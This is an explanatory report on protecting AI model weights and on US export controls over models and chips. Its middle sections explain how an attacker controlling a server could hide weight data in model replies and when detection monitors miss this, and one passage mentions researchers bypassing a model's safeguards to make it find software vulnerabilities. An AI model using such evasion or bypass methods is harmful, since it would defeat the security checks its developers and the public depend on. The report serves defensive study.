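When a developer sells a model through a cloud company, the weights may run on machines that the developer doesn't own. The cloud company's technicians have physical access to those machines, and its administrators control much of the software. Anthropic's scaling policy has required it to document how a model will meet the security standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner uses different safeguards, but this documentation helps only to the extent that the partner follows it.

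Encrypted execution, or confidential computing, reduces how much the developer must trust the partner. The developer sends the partner encrypted weights and keeps the key. Before the partner's machine can run them, its hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running in a protected part of the machine. If the statement matches an approved list, the developer's key service releases the key to that protected part alone. The weights stay unencrypted there while the model runs, but the machine's owner can't read them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 they considered it too immature for production. Attestations might one day also help outsiders check a developer's claims, but that is harder because the developer would be the party under suspicion.

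A customer may also want the weights on its own premises. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, announced that it would install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the plan as a joint project with Microsoft that would also give access to researchers from the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

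Keating (2026), in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the supercomputer in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The August announcement doesn't describe the delivery. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes Keating's passage, which dates the delivery to May 2025 and the machine's move to the secure network to August. If both dates are right, the weights were on the machine for about three months before it joined that network.

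The briefcases protected the files in transit, but after delivery the laboratory controlled the building, the network and access to the machine. OpenAI's two-person rule could then no longer stop further copying unless the contract or encryption extended it to Los Alamos. A classified network is well protected against theft from outside, but it also makes it harder for the developer to see what happens to its model.

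### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are large, which gives the defender an advantage. A model of 1.05 terabytes contains 8.4 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes:

8.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes

A security team could easily miss a transfer that short. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the place where the weights are stored, the same transfer takes:

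1,050 ÷ 10 = 105 days

Under the cap, the large model would take 105 days to get out, which is long enough for someone to notice and intervene. The cap protects smaller models less. A 54-gigabyte model would get out in less than six days, so a developer that wants equal protection for it needs a lower cap. The cap would also slow the developer's own transfers, and moving the large model to a new data centre would take just as long. The developer therefore needs an exempt route for approved transfers, and two-person approval matters most on that route.

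RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them a very useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful. The disagreement makes sense given how much data a commercial model sends out. Rinberg and colleagues note that a provider's data-centre traffic often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day. A cap of 10 gigabytes on all traffic, equivalent to roughly 2.5 billion tokens of plain text, would shut down much of such a service. If the cap exempts replies to customers, an attacker who controls the server that writes them could try to hide pieces of the weights there.

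### Recomputing the replies

One defence against this is inference verification, which checks the computation that produces a model's replies. The defender recomputes a sample of replies on a second, trusted computer and measures any difference that ordinary computing noise can't explain.

This is possible because a model's randomness is reproducible. The software draws each token from the model's probabilities, using a number called a seed to generate all its random choices. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, a second computer should draw the same tokens, apart from small differences caused by rounding. Computers round off when they add many numbers, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests a chip is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one is drawn.

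In the system of Rinberg and colleagues, a gateway between the model's server and the outside world records each prompt, reply and seed, along with the model and code versions. A separate verification server picks records at random. It processes each recorded reply in one pass and calculates what the token at every position should have been, given the text before it. The server doesn't regenerate the reply, because a single different token would change the rest of the text. Processing the recorded reply is also typically three to ten times as fast as generating it. Security staff investigate any large discrepancy.

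For each position *t* and each possible token *i*, the verifier estimates a likelihood *L*ₜ(*i*): the chance that an honest server with this seed, allowing for rounding noise, would have produced that token. It accepts the tokens whose likelihood reaches a threshold τ:

*A*ₜ(τ) = { *i* : *L*ₜ(*i*) ≥ τ }

If every token in a reply is acceptable, the reply can carry at most this much hidden data:

hidden bits ≤ Σₜ log₂ |*A*ₜ(τ)|

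Here |*A*ₜ(τ)| is the number of acceptable tokens at position *t*. If only one token is acceptable, the server has no choice and the position carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit. Without verification, a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would allow 17 bits. The bound holds however clever the attacker's code, because it depends only on the number of choices available.

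Once the seed is fixed, an honest model usually has very little choice of token. In the experiments, noise could change the token at about 2% of positions. Rinberg and colleagues derive a tighter limit under stricter conditions, which include keeping the seed from whoever receives the hidden data and limiting how many alternatives the server can try. A reply of *ℓ* tokens can then carry at most about *ℓp* log₂ *q* hidden bits, where *p* is the share of positions with a real choice and *q* is the number of options at each. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 2, the limit for a 500-token reply is about 10 bits. They call this a very simplified model, since an attacker might find prompts that offer more choices than usual.

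They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the likelihood score wrongly gave about 0.1% of honestly drawn tokens the worst possible rating. They therefore added a second check, based on how highly the model had ranked the token before any randomness was added. A low-likelihood token counts as suspicious if it was among the model's top choices, and as dangerous if it was not.

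With both checks, hidden data could take up less than 0.5% of the traffic from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. A two-day transfer would take at least 400 days. Stealing the 1.05-terabyte model through a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take 210 days instead of about 25 hours. The paper gives a false-alarm rate below 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions.

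The method works only if the records are complete, the attacker cannot control the seeds or predict which replies the verifier will check, and the verification server does not leak the weights itself. It covers data hidden in replies and assumes that the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as stealing a disk. It also offers no protection if the model, running on an untampered server, would reveal its weights as part of its intended behaviour. Rinberg and colleagues present the method as one layer of a larger defence, able to detect hidden data but not to stop a theft by itself.

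Checking a random sample of messages for hidden data can be enough. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But the checker may not recognise it, because replies without hidden data contain odd tokens too. The 2025 paper leaves open how to combine many weak signs to decide when to raise the alarm.

### An alarm that can run indefinitely

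A simple rule is to raise the alarm at the first dangerous token. Even if only 0.01% of honest tokens trigger it, 250 replies of 500 tokens would produce about 12 false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested this rule in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* and found that it flagged 98% to 100% of honest streams of 250 replies. It also missed every leak by the weaker of their two simulated attackers, who doesn't know the seed. Their paper is closer to a repair of Rinberg and colleagues' work than a rebuttal, since that earlier paper had not proposed the rule as a finished alarm and Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both.

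Their replacement keeps a running score for the whole stream. The verifier notes each token that differs from the one the seed prescribes, and the gap between the top two tokens at that point. Noise can easily cause such a mismatch when the top two are nearly tied, but seldom when one is far ahead. For each of seven gap sizes, the verifier records whether a reply contains a mismatch with a gap at least that large. Replies from a period when the server was known to be honest show how often replies normally contain one.

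Each margin has its own score, which starts at 1. After every reply, the verifier multiplies it by:

*E* = 1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the reply contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't, and *q* is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate. The stake λ depends only on earlier replies. If *q* is 0.1 and λ is 2, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. When mismatches occur at the honest rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score grows on average only if mismatches become more frequent than that.

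The alarm sounds when *M*, the average of the seven scores, reaches 1/α. A gambler who plays only fair games has at most one chance in 200 of ever turning one dollar into 200, however long the evening lasts, and the same mathematics gives:

P(*M* ever reaches 1/α on honest traffic) ≤ α + γ

The term γ accounts for the risk that the trial period underestimated an honest rate. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set α and γ at 0.005 each, so the alarm sounds at 200 and the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, even if the monitor runs for years.

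They tested this on four open-weight models, building 1,000 streams of 250 replies for each setting by resampling. No honest stream set off the alarm. The monitor caught every leak by the attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed can stay much closer to normal behaviour, and the results for that case varied widely. The table shows these results at the highest leak rate tested for each model.

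| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Leaks caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.0304 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.0464 | 1.7% |

The monitor failed on the two models whose honest replies were noisiest. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, but four models are too few to show that this design caused the failures. Leaks at lower rates were harder to catch on the other two models as well.

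An undetected leak at these rates would still be very slow. At 0.0304 bits per token, leaking the 1.05-terabyte model would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, or some 250 billion tokens, would need about three years to produce them, by which time the model would probably be out of date. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could leak much faster, because a password or a customer's private prompt needs very few bits.

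The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as in the trial period. A developer that updates its serving code every week would have to recalibrate each time, using a server it knows is uncompromised. The tests also processed one request at a time. Commercial servers process many together, which is the most common source of this noise, so even an uncompromised server's replies might mismatch more often, making a leak harder to detect. Neither paper reports a test on a commercial frontier model.

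### The cost to research

Security rules can slow the people who build successors, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow them. Controls on rare events are the least disruptive. A company doesn't open a data centre every day, so requiring a second signature for each new copy of the weights adds little work, but requiring one for every experiment would seriously burden researchers who run dozens a day. Copy-resistant interfaces ease the conflict by letting many people use a model while very few can export it. Some work, such as finding out why a training run has failed, still needs closer access.

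Inference verification takes little research time because it runs beside the main service and checks only a sample. It needs separate trusted machines, and its record of customers' prompts and replies is a privacy risk. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, with closer review only when a count gets high. The checks also reveal ordinary faults in the serving software, so a developer might want them even if it thought theft was unlikely.

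Applying the strictest measures to every model is much harder to justify. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair an urgent fault. A rival would also want the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. Isolating the weights prevents a thief from running that model, but a competitor with the know-how and enough chips could train its own.

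For most internal models, central storage, two-person approval for exports and a cap on outbound data seem worth the modest burden they impose. Full isolation makes sense when a stolen copy could do serious harm, as with an unsafeguarded model that can write working attack code. Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, which gives some idea of the delay a developer will accept. Governments can, for reasons of their own, restrict which nationalities may work with the weights, and such rules would add to the burden on developers.

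## Can a government decide who may use a model and where?

Governments usually use export law to control who may receive a sensitive technology. Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives this power to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

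### Three ways to export a model

Export law applies most clearly to a model when a developer sends the weight files to a server abroad. This is an ordinary export, whether the files travel over a network or on a physical drive, and sending them on to a third country is a re-export. If the weights are a controlled item, every copy that crosses a border needs a licence or an exemption.

A developer can also export a model without sending it abroad. US law treats giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology or source code as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. For example, a company that lets a Canadian engineer open a controlled file in San Francisco has legally exported it to Canada. The rule doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so it matters which category weights belong to. Weights are hard to classify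 because programmers can't read them like source code, but they aren't a program either.

Export law fits least well when a company sells answers from a hosted model. A customer in Toronto who sends a question to a data centre in Virginia receives text, but the weights stay in Virginia and the customer never sees them. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In earlier guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

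BIS also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. Both law firms take the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't have this power yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because agencies sometimes seek a statute to remove doubt about a power they already claim.

Two theories would bring hosted access within the existing law. The first is that selling a model's answers gradually transfers the model, if a customer can use enough of them to train an imitation, a process called distillation. An essay on the Harvard Law Review Blog replies that people can also extract technology from object code with enough work, yet the law doesn't treat handing over object code as releasing that technology. The essay attributes the second theory to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who suggests that an individual answer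 might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory is more promising because the user receives the answer. But it would justify controls on particular answers, such as instructions for building a controlled device, and a filter could block those without denying every foreigner access to the model.

### The one control written for weights

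The United States has written one export control specifically for model weights. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mainly governed where advanced chips could go, but it also added an entry for weights, 4E091, to the control list. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so by listing weights there, BIS classified them as a computer technology.

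The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption made sense because a foreign buyer could have downloaded something better for free, but each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. A licence exception eased exports to close allies. A companion "foreign direct product" rule extended American jurisdiction to things made abroad with American technology. Under that rule, a foreign company that trained a large model on American-designed chips could have needed a US licence to send the weights elsewhere.

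Companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a new BIS rule, mainly about remote use of advanced chips, removed the entry, its companion rule and the licence exception on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In the new rule, BIS acknowledges that its predecessor "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

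4E091 came closer than any other American rule to governing individual copies, since it applied each time weight files were transferred across a border. Because BIS never enforced it, nobody knows how it would have worked. BIS might have had to decide, for instance, whether a quantised copy of a controlled model was still controlled, or whether a small fine-tuning supplement needed its own licence.

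### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations, the Commerce Department restricted two models by other means. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required the company to "submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*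 (2026).

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow without one. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, a section of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of BIS's regulations, lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

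Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but the order depended on citizenship, so it covered a French student in Boston as well as one in Paris. Many requests also come from software. The National Law Review notes that a company's internal tools or autonomous agents may pass on requests from foreign employees and contractors, in which case Anthropic would see only the company's account. Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

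Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, although Bloomberg found no facts in the letter to support this. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), carries out such assessments.

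Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed both the evidence and the procedure. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

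Two weeks of testing further supported Anthropic's position. Fable 5 had produced code to exploit only one of the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result, but most of the models are public, so outsiders with the report could repeat the tests.

The tests don't rule out a wider bypass. Without its filters, Fable 5 could write attack code as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks someone will probably eventually find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of these abilities. The disagreement was over how much evidence of such a bypass the government needed before it could act, and the government hadn't published a standard.

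### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote in a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown, but the letter didn't exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5.

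Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore came back first. The government probably found it easier to approve because officials could examine its short list of user organisations one by one, whereas Fable 5's users were members of the public. Oddly, permission depended on the product's name even though the two products share the same weights. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use those weights as Mythos 5 but needed a licence to use them as Fable 5, with more safeguards.

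Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

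Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW summarised. Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
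- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry

None of these commitments limits how many copies of the weights Anthropic may make or where it may keep them.

### Was the order lawful?

Brian Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, assessed the order in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* before the letter became public, and correctly identified the 2018 Act as its likely basis. He noted that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip exporters, but those concerned particular customers in China who might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Egan called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it barred every foreign national from something previously free of export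 controls.

The text of the letter changes part of this analysis because Lutnick relied on the risk from military intelligence, not weapons of mass destruction. That risk is a much better fit for a model that can find security holes, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the concern some factual basis. But the regulation is tied to specific countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person.

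*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology. If officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This view also makes the order's breadth easier to defend. An intelligence officer in Beijing could use an account registered in Canada, so a ban on Chinese customers alone would do little if the provider couldn't tell who its customers were. The order's coverage of Anthropic's own staff is harder to explain, because the company knew their identities.

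Courts might also have sided with the government. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that judges give the government considerable leeway on national security. Commentators had expected courts to quickly strike down the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, it adds, but the designation was still in force. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority for the June order plausible but the facts murky. Still, judges could defer to officials on how dangerous the model was and decide for themselves whether answering a question legally counts as an export, which is the weakest part of the government's case.

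Procedure is another weak point. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. That answer may be enough for the military-intelligence regulation, but it isn't obviously enough for the power over emerging technologies, which the lawmakers had asked about.

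No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned.

Egan also argued that if the administration won't consider broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives, which leave the industry guessing. That is slightly too pessimistic, because BIS could instead identify the technical features that worry it and then publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on the list, as Mayer Brown describes. Every developer could then see which models were covered, and it would be harder to single out one company, as some people suspected the government had done in this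 case. The Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to many more models from other companies.

### Are weights speech?

A licensing rule for weights could also conflict with the US First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require an official's permission before someone may speak. In the 1990s, the State Department refused under export law to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein share an encryption algorithm he had written. Lawfare recounts that a district court held that both his academic paper and his source code were speech, and that the restriction on his paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

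Weights are a harder case than source code because people don't write or read them. An article in Lawfare nevertheless argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech". The law professor Peter Salib takes a middle position. He argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them, but that a model can be a tool that helps people speak, like a loudspeaker. The First Amendment still limits how government may regulate such tools, though less strictly. Salib's view seems the most convincing for a hosted model, which people use for their own writing. It gives less guidance on a researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them, which looks more like what Bernstein wanted to do.

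Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out a well-known version of these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a film censor to decide within a short, fixed period, go to court promptly to block a film, and bear the burden of proof there. If Commerce had faced similar rules in June 2026, it would have had to defend its order before a judge within days. Instead, Anthropic negotiated for 18 days over evidence that it had at first received only verbally.

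Missing a deadline is riskier for a licensing office than for a film censor because copying is irreversible, and weights may leave the country for good. Officials may also need weeks to test a model, and some of their evidence may be secret. A law could meet much of this objection by allowing a temporary block while a judge reviews the evidence, in private if necessary. The objection is also much weaker for hosted access, which the developer can withdraw within hours, as Anthropic did, although withdrawal can't undo harm that users have already caused. Vagle's approach would slow the government somewhat and give companies more opportunities to litigate, but a licensing law built this way would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

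### What power remains

Since 19 November 2026, the American control list has had no entry specifically for model weights. General restrictions still apply to them, such as embargoes on certain countries and bans on supplying them to foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department withdrew its demands on Anthropic but kept the powers behind them, so it can still send another letter like the one in June or publish an interim control.

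The threat of a letter may be enough to make a developer limit who can use a model. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. S&P Global reports that Kessler, in his July testimony, pointed out that any developer tempted to skip voluntary pre-release review has now seen that BIS can restrict its models by other means. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary that review is after the Anthropic order.

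Whether BIS has power over hosted access is still unsettled. The November rule suggests that BIS is growing more confident about controlling remote services, since the rule restricts remote use of chips without waiting for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. But a court could hold that the 2018 Act doesn't authorize BIS to control remote access to chips or models.

None of these powers governs copying within the United States for Americans' use. An American company that copies its weights from Virginia to Oregon for American staff exports nothing, however many copies it makes. The gap left by 4E091 affects copies sent abroad. If an American developer wanted to give its weights to a Brazilian company in December 2026, it would need a licence for any advanced chips it sent along, but no listed control would require one for the weights. Commerce could still try to stop the transfer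 by letter if it saw a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence and learned of the plan in time.

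## Can control over chips limit copies?

Weight files cost almost nothing to copy, but a copy is of little use without chips to run it. AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Governments can license their sale, inspectors can visit them, and cloud companies already meter their use for billing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes controls on chip factories, distributors and users. These controls are meant to stop dangerous training runs, but copies need chips too, so the same controls could limit copying.

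The limit comes from a simple division:

replicas running at once ≤ chips available ÷ chips per replica

Each replica of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator with 140 such chips can run at most ten. This limit doesn't apply to stored copies. The operator could keep another hundred on ordinary disks and load one whenever enough chips became free. Control over chips also doesn't determine which model runs on them, so an operator could replace an approved model with an unapproved successor on the same machines.

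### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have covered renting advanced chips as well as buying them. Before then, companies in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Anyone with a model's weights can run copies of it on rented chips.

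The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access to advanced chips through a new data-centre control, section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know the destination is a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

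A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An Irish subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore restricted, even if all its staff are Irish. This test is easier to apply than the one in the June order against Anthropic, which depended on the nationality of every user.

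The rule can apply to a data centre anywhere outside the United States, including in an allied country. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule's text doesn't cover them. A Chinese company would trigger the control by renting 5,000 chips in Norway but not by renting them in Virginia.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two connected buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", sites that share resources and workloads over a network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule leaves unclear whether the operator must also add up the computing power rented by separate customers. Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 of Nvidia's H100 chips from one data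 centre. Their combined computing power exceeds the threshold, though no single company comes close to it.

Before selling chips to a foreign data centre, suppliers must also obtain information on how it screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Without this presumption, a supplier could protect itself by not asking.

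The rule's preamble also extends the control to unrestricted customers that do work for restricted companies. It covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or, in the words Holland & Knight quote, is "providing SI models to" one. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) That last category could include a Singaporean firm that rents chips to run a model for a client in Shanghai. The quoted phrase doesn't distinguish between handing over the weights and selling answers from a hosted model. If it includes selling answers, the rule restricts some hosted access to models by controlling the chips, even though no listed control now applies to the weights.

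The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre later starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, whoever holds the chips needs BIS's permission, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and a pending application isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant", but according to WilmerHale, BIS appears to mean the same threshold. BIS decides applications case by case, so a licence is possible.

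Suppliers are exempt from the licence requirement if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products or chooses the next video. The system can rank or filter existing content but not generate any, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes an apparent contradiction, because the preamble gives operators of these systems only 90 days before they need a licence. The exemption is also hard to police, because a company could switch chips from ranking videos to running a language model on the same day, and the change wouldn't appear in the supplier's report.

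### What the threshold allows

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in its fastest version, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some calculations involving zeros and doubles the nominal speed. TPP excludes the shortcut, so the relevant speed is half as high:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

A restricted company could therefore use up to 757 H100s without a licence. The National Law Review estimates that the maximum number is lower for newer chips.

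| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold is less than half of that, but it applies to the computing power a data centre makes available to restricted companies, not the size of a shipment.

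BIS wants to keep these companies from training or running advanced models. The threshold is much better suited to preventing training. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP amounts to 750,000 trillion operations per second. If a training run used 40% of that capacity, which is a reasonable rate, a full year would produce:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a company below the threshold would struggle to train a frontier model from scratch. But if it already had the weights of a frontier model with 1.05 trillion parameters, it could run 54 replicas on its 757 chips, at 14 chips per replica. It could also produce many successors by fine-tuning.

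TPP is also an imperfect measure of how many replicas will fit, because it is based on speed and not memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A replica of the large model needs only eight H200s, so the same threshold allows 94 replicas.

Replicas are also easier to spread across sites than a training run. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections, which could make separate sites "linked" under the rule. Replicas don't need to communicate with one another, so a company could rent 400 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres and run 28 replicas in each, 84 in total, while every data centre stayed below the threshold.

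### The dispute over authority

Under BIS's earlier guidance, providing computing capacity is not an export. The new rule largely avoids a direct conflict with that guidance by requiring a licence for the chips rather than the rental. When a data centre takes on too much restricted business, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" of the chips, even though they stay in the same racks under the same owner.

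WilmerHale sees this as an apparent attempt to regulate services by companies outside the United States, and doubts that the 2018 Act clearly supports every part of the rule. The law firm Wiley takes a milder view in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), writing that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. The rule's legal basis is stronger for new sales, because export law has long let BIS consider what a buyer will do with a product. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company has already bought and installed, since nothing changes hands when that company accepts a new customer.

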